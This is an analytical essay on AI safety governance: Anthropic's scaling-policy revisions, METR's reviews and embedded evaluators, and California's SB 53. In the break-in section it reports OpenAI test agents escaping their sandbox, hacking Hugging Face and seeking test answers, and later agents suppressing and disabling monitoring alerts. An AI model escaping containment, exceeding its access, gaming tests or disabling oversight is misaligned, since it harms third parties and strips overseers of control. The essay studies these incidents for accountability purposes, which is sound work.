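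People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still accept such a rule. It puts safeguards in place in time if weapon-building AI arrives next year, and requires little beyond testing if such AI never arrives.

Testing is the hard part of these policies. The ideal experiment would give amateurs an AI adviser and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can run it safely. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. These work well for weak models, because a model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task. They show very little about strong models, because a model that passes might or might not be able to do it.

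In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was below the company's threshold for AI that can do AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Early frameworks differed in how firmly they committed companies to a specific response to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to stop developing any that remained above "high". Google DeepMind planned to decide case by case which safeguards a dangerous capability would require.

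### Nine versions of one policy

The table lists the main changes to Anthropic's policy. Most come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, regular tests, and a pause if safeguards fall behind | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Longest gap between tests goes from three months to six; several fixed testing rules become general ones |
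| 2.1, March 2025 | A further weapons threshold; the research threshold splits in two | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months; published safety goals | The promise to pause regardless of competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer research threshold | |
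| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised weapons threshold and new rules on updates between reports | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose redactions | A narrower research threshold; fewer staff see the full risk report |

The trust in version 3.2 is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

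In 2023 Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic kept that promise in its written policy until 2026 but relaxed some of the rules around it. After the first year it reviewed its own compliance and published four shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late. In another area, the tests lacked the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power. The policy's next version doubled the time allowed between tests and dropped the sixfold margin.

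Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such small lapses. It also had sensible reasons for the changes, since rushed tests tend to be worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. Still, it responded to its reported results by loosening two rules, whereas a ratchet should only tighten them.

The timing of version 2.2 was also awkward, because Anthropic was changing a standard it was about to have to meet. The revision took effect eight days before the company first applied its third safety level, ASL-3, to a new model, and it removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that weapons advice was more likely to reach large numbers of people through someone getting around a public model's safeguards than through theft.

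### The end of the pledge to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy paired each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company only to the first. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

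Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concluded that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce the total risk depends on how its rivals would respond. In an invented example, three rivals each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and Anthropic adds 1. If Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't change, the total would fall from 7% to 6%. The pause would do net harm only if it raised the risk from each rival by more than a third of a point on average, perhaps because they no longer had a safety-minded competitor to keep up with. Nobody has measured this effect.

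Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and it acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. By one critic's account, Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later.

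Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it was free to change the terms. But a promise to pause is only useful when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and competition is the main one. The critics are right that this kind of promise now deserves little weight unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated research:

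- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safety.

Neither covers a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic can also carry on when it is unsure about its competitors, because the duty to delay begins only once it has good evidence about them. The company can still pause in other cases, and later in 2026 it postponed a training run.

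Anthropic's published safety goals work more like a ratchet. The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its own progress and set new goals as it meets them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two goals and replaced one of those two with more detailed goals. The replaced goal was only to launch some ambitious research projects, which is much easier than completing them.

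Loosening the policy itself is fairly easy. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must then publish the new text and list the differences. The main obstacle is this publicity, which did not stop the company from dropping its pledge to pause.

### Twelve frameworks scored

Most other companies promise less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason. The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

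They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion. If one company scores 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10% and 60%, each averages 35% but the ceiling is 60%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
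| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Risk identification has the lowest median score, mainly because few companies commit to looking for dangers they have not already listed. But risk analysis is weakest in a more worrying way, because even a company that copied all the best practices would score only 28%. On governance, companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For example, only Anthropic described a post similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

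Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how likely or how large the harm would be. By contrast, the NRC ties its red rating for scrams to an added 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, a threshold that outsiders can dispute and a regulator can apply.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from their practice, and looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was. Mature industries have also had decades to develop their practices. The study dates from December 2025, so Anthropic's top score was for a policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

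Companies have also been slow to keep simpler promises. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by a summit in early 2025, and a few more joined them later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published one. In "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on pledges they had made to the American government from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have kept these promises without disclosing it.

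### METR reads the risk reports

Risk reports are supposed to make up for the looser commitments by letting outsiders judge whether Anthropic is right to go ahead. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published several reviews of them. METR (2026) concluded in May that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

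In its second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also judged the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

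A company that argues its model is too weak to be dangerous has to make that argument again for every stronger model, and one day it will fail. An argument based on good safeguards might last longer, but examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

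METR had much better access for its next assessment. From mid-August to late October, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

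The main estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index, was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

The number matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the earlier rate of progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects that rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate, rather than 18-fold.

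Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the threshold depends only on the overall pace of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI doubles it back to the old rate, the threshold is not met. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and it argues that a steady pace may stay steady. The drawback is that research could come to depend heavily on AI without meeting the threshold.

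In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and a figure above two was considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

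Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, nobody could say with confidence whether the company had crossed it. The policy lets Anthropic decide whether to give itself the benefit of the doubt in such cases. A stricter rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise, which it could not have done with METR's figures.

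Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have prompted this, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the penalties for misleading investors are much heavier than any for a misleading risk report.

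The policy's condition has therefore been met. It now calls for Anthropic to carry out security research projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment systematically, strengthen testing of its safeguards, and produce risk reports that at least one outsider reviews. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist theft by well-resourced attackers and controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass, but it does not promise to reach that standard itself before it continues.

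Crossing the threshold also affects outside review. A report must undergo full outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. This requirement should apply to future reports, though Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Because Anthropic based its November statement on future models, it could still argue that its current models are not "highly capable".

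### What a disclosed redaction tells a reader

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. It said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

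From this disclosure, readers learn that some evidence is missing, roughly what kind it is, and that METR could state its main conclusions freely. Without it, they might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

But readers cannot check the conclusions. Suppose an evaluator has ten findings, of which seven suggest rapid acceleration and three suggest little change. If the company redacts six of the seven, the public sees one finding that suggests rapid acceleration and three that suggest little change. If a note says that important evidence is missing, readers know not to simply tally the remaining findings, but they still cannot assess the six that were redacted. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different expert might have reached a different conclusion.

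*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers learn that METR saw no clear barrier, but they cannot see how thoroughly METR looked or what it counted as a barrier.

Outside reviews can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases noted in the report. The report examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside a company, which probably involves fewer trade secrets than how to do AI research faster.

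Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had argued for much more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She says published evidence would also let companies copy one another's safety methods and would expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. In her view, talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

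However, Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting. If METR published exactly how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, other companies could use the details to speed up their own, which is the danger the report is about. Other industries usually solve this problem by showing the full evidence to a regulator that can keep it confidential. The NRC, for example, sees nuclear plants' security figures and keeps them confidential. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report.

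### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began to give six METR employees lasting access to its systems, with company equipment and a place to work. OpenAI announced agreements the next month with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms compare as follows with those of METR's October review:

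| | METR's October review | METR inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies equipment and free use of its models | METR takes no payment |
| What they may see | The internal risk report | About as much as Anthropic's own risk team | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
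| Can the company block publication? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it redact or delay? | It could redact anything | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports the comparison with Anthropic's own risk team in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at third-party evaluator METR employee-level internal access"). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

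These terms are a clear improvement on those in October, which let Anthropic block publication of METR's review. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) confirms that METR also gets no fee. The factories in Gujarat, by contrast, paid auditors who then reported what the factories wanted. But the company still chooses its evaluator, and METR needs future access to do its work, so it may still depend on the company's goodwill.

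Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

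Anthropic's rules for formal reviews of its risk reports partly protect reviewers' independence. They exclude anyone who has a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate there, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each reviewer. They don't exclude people with ordinary friendships at the company, which are hard to avoid in such a small field.

The other conditions from the field evidence are mostly missing. Nobody re-checks a random sample of the evaluators' findings, though such re-checks were central to the Gujarat reform. OpenAI's four assessors could check one another only if their agreed scopes overlapped. It would help if two of them independently estimated the same figure from the same records. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*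 (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Evaluators inside a company can at least see records before anyone prepares them for outsiders. At Anthropic, they may also hear more from employees, because company policy lets staff report violations anonymously, forbids retaliation and bars the use of non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. Similar protections make pilots willing to report incidents, though Anthropic also writes and enforces these rules itself.

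The largest gap is the lack of penalties. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and still failed to get SVB's problems fixed in time. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. It can publish a critical report, and if Anthropic responded by withdrawing its access, METR could publish that too.

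## California's AI transparency law and the Hugging Face break-in

California can punish Anthropic for breaking its own safety policy, while METR cannot. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California officials said the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

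### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after his stronger bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security".

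Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They based their advice on the principle "trust but verify". They named transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn these into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

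| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Incidents to report | Those that raise the risk of a disaster, including a model acting on its own | Mostly those that have already killed or injured someone |
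| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom said it "does a little, not enough", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The law covers only the largest models, a limit he had criticised in SB 1047.

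*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that SB 53 starts modestly because legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law is intended as the first step of a ratchet. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the state uses that evidence to decide what to require next. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives much the same rationale.

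### What developers must publish and report

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would fall under the law, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

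Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year:

| What the developer must provide | Who sees it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Report on each new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
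| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

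Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, though the act's fines apply only to large ones.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, its security and its use of outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. Violations of a vague framework would be hard to detect, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less.

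Carnegie and ARI disagree about the "verify" half of the law. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, says the law provides no systematic way to do so and leaves enforcement dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text supports ARI. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the act gives it no inspectors and does not require anyone to audit a developer. The attorney general can investigate, but needs a reason to begin.

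Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is. For the smallest company in the "large" category, a $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue, too little to deter it from hiding a costly incident.

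The whistleblower chapter bars developers from retaliating against staff who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

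These terms are strong, but they protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed the protected group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

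### Yearly reviews that cannot change the rules

SB 53 calls for three yearly reports to the legislature, starting around 1 January 2027:

- The Office of Emergency Services summarises the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.
- The attorney general does the same for whistleblowers' reports.
- The Department of Technology recommends whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

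The department's review is the law's built-in ratchet, but it doesn't change the law by itself. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, while the final version leaves that to the legislature, as FPF's *California's SB 53* explains. The review also covers only who is subject to the law. The law doesn't require anyone to reconsider the fine, the 15-day deadline or what counts as a critical safety incident.

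The definitions need regular review. As training methods improve, a company can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the law would not treat it as a frontier model. The department must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. That requirement is sensible, but it may favour keeping a simple compute threshold even when the threshold no longer identifies the most capable models.

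The first incident summary may also mislead legislators. It can include only incidents that someone reported and the office reviewed, and most of the serious events of 2026 seem to have fallen below the threshold for mandatory reporting. A nearly empty summary would look like evidence that the existing rules are enough.

Nothing in the act makes it hard to loosen. A later legislature can weaken it by an ordinary vote, and it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

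### The break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked it over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and looked for the answers to the test.

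Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The damage was limited. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. But OpenAI's monitoring missed hundreds of its agents attacking Hugging Face for two days, and even a strict law cannot make a company report an attack it has not detected.

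Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Some of Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. When KQED covered the Hugging Face case in July, Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed no similar incidents. As with New York's hiring audits, the lack of disclosure could mean either that there was nothing to disclose or that nobody had told the public.

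### Why the law did not require a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The Hugging Face case compares with them as follows:

| Kind of incident | What the law requires | The break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with or theft of weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No known injuries |
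| Catastrophe | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, coming to pass | Five datasets accessed |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injuries |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

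Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. They were clearly right about three of the four kinds.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Its exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of test. The rest of the clause gives OpenAI a better argument, because an agent can break through a security control without deceiving anyone, and the law does not say how large an increase in catastrophic risk is "material".

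A later case seems to fit the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agents were in ordinary internal use rather than a test. Outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI reported the case to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

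SB 1047 might well have required a report in July. The bill listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as one way an incident could raise the risk of a disaster, and it did not require that anyone be hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not raise the risk of a disaster on the scale the bill covered.

Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone.

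### The missing risk tiers

By September OpenAI also faced allegations that it had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. They came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company said it would rate each new model from tier one to tier three on each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the documents published with these releases included any tiers.

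OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that this framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that occurred in July.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would help it answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but probably would not satisfy the duty to publish summaries of the assessments made under it. The Midas Project seems to have a good case on loss of control, which the statute lists as a source of catastrophic risk. Its case on harmful manipulation, another of OpenAI's four dangers, is weaker because the statute does not list it.

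Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The episode does show one benefit of published frameworks, since a small nonprofit with no access to the company could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it released.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect against cyber incidents throughout a model's development.

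OpenAI proposed defining an incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. Some near misses might also qualify, because the word "could" means that no data has to have been lost. But the definition would leave out agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems or switched off its monitoring. It might also exclude an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, because doing so need not expose anything confidential. GovAI, a research organisation, lists such an attempt among the recent incidents.

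In July, Wiener told KQED that his law, SB 53, was still strong, though he did not consider the work finished. By September, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session was due to end, which left little time for a new bill. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed, among other things, to get enough information about serious incidents to the government. When a company asks for stricter rules on itself, tightening them becomes politically easier, but OpenAI also tried to set how far the rules would go.

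### The state's lawsuit

On 3 August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November.

The complaint's title cites two older laws, not SB 53. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The other concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

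The older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking its disclosure rules. They also apply whether or not the break-in was a critical safety incident. A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. The complaint does allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

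The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it named. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the maximum would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger.

The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. California courts have applied nuisance law to lead paint manufacturers, whose product harmed many households, but the July attack hit one company and exposed little data. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said it had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office.

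OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but the public cannot judge because, according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. The state learned the number by investigating a break-in that was already public. SB 53's reporting system had not required OpenAI to provide it.

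### New York and Illinois

New York followed California in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, but it goes further on reporting deadlines and fines. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers.

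A 72-hour deadline would help the state warn other possible victims, but only if the event counts as an incident under the law. The higher fine makes little difference to companies of this size. The new office may matter more, because its staff will have the ongoing job of reading what developers send, whereas California gave that work to an emergency agency with many other duties.

Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi and colleagues. This makes it harder for developers to escape the rules by influencing one legislature, but it also spreads the weaknesses of California's model.

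### Seven repairs to incident reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written by Zaheed Kara in September 2026, recommends seven changes for American states and the European Union. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the break-in, but Kara found gaps in the EU's reporting system too.

| Recommendation | The gap it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | SB 53 mostly waits for deaths or injuries |
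| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The July agents were under evaluation |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigations so far have been voluntary and limited |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own tests |
| Specify which data developers must keep | SB 53 requires them to keep only the originals of redacted documents |
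| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | Disclosure can invite a lawsuit |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | One company's fix does not protect the others |

The first of these would matter most. The TWA crew who hit a mountain in 1974 might have lived if they had heard about the United crew's near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, likewise counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not.

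Explicitly covering evaluations would change SB 53 less than it seems, because the law's definition already includes models in testing, apart from the exception in the deception clause. The Hugging Face case fell outside the definition mainly because the harm was too small, so the law still would not have covered it if evaluations had been added without lowering the harm threshold.

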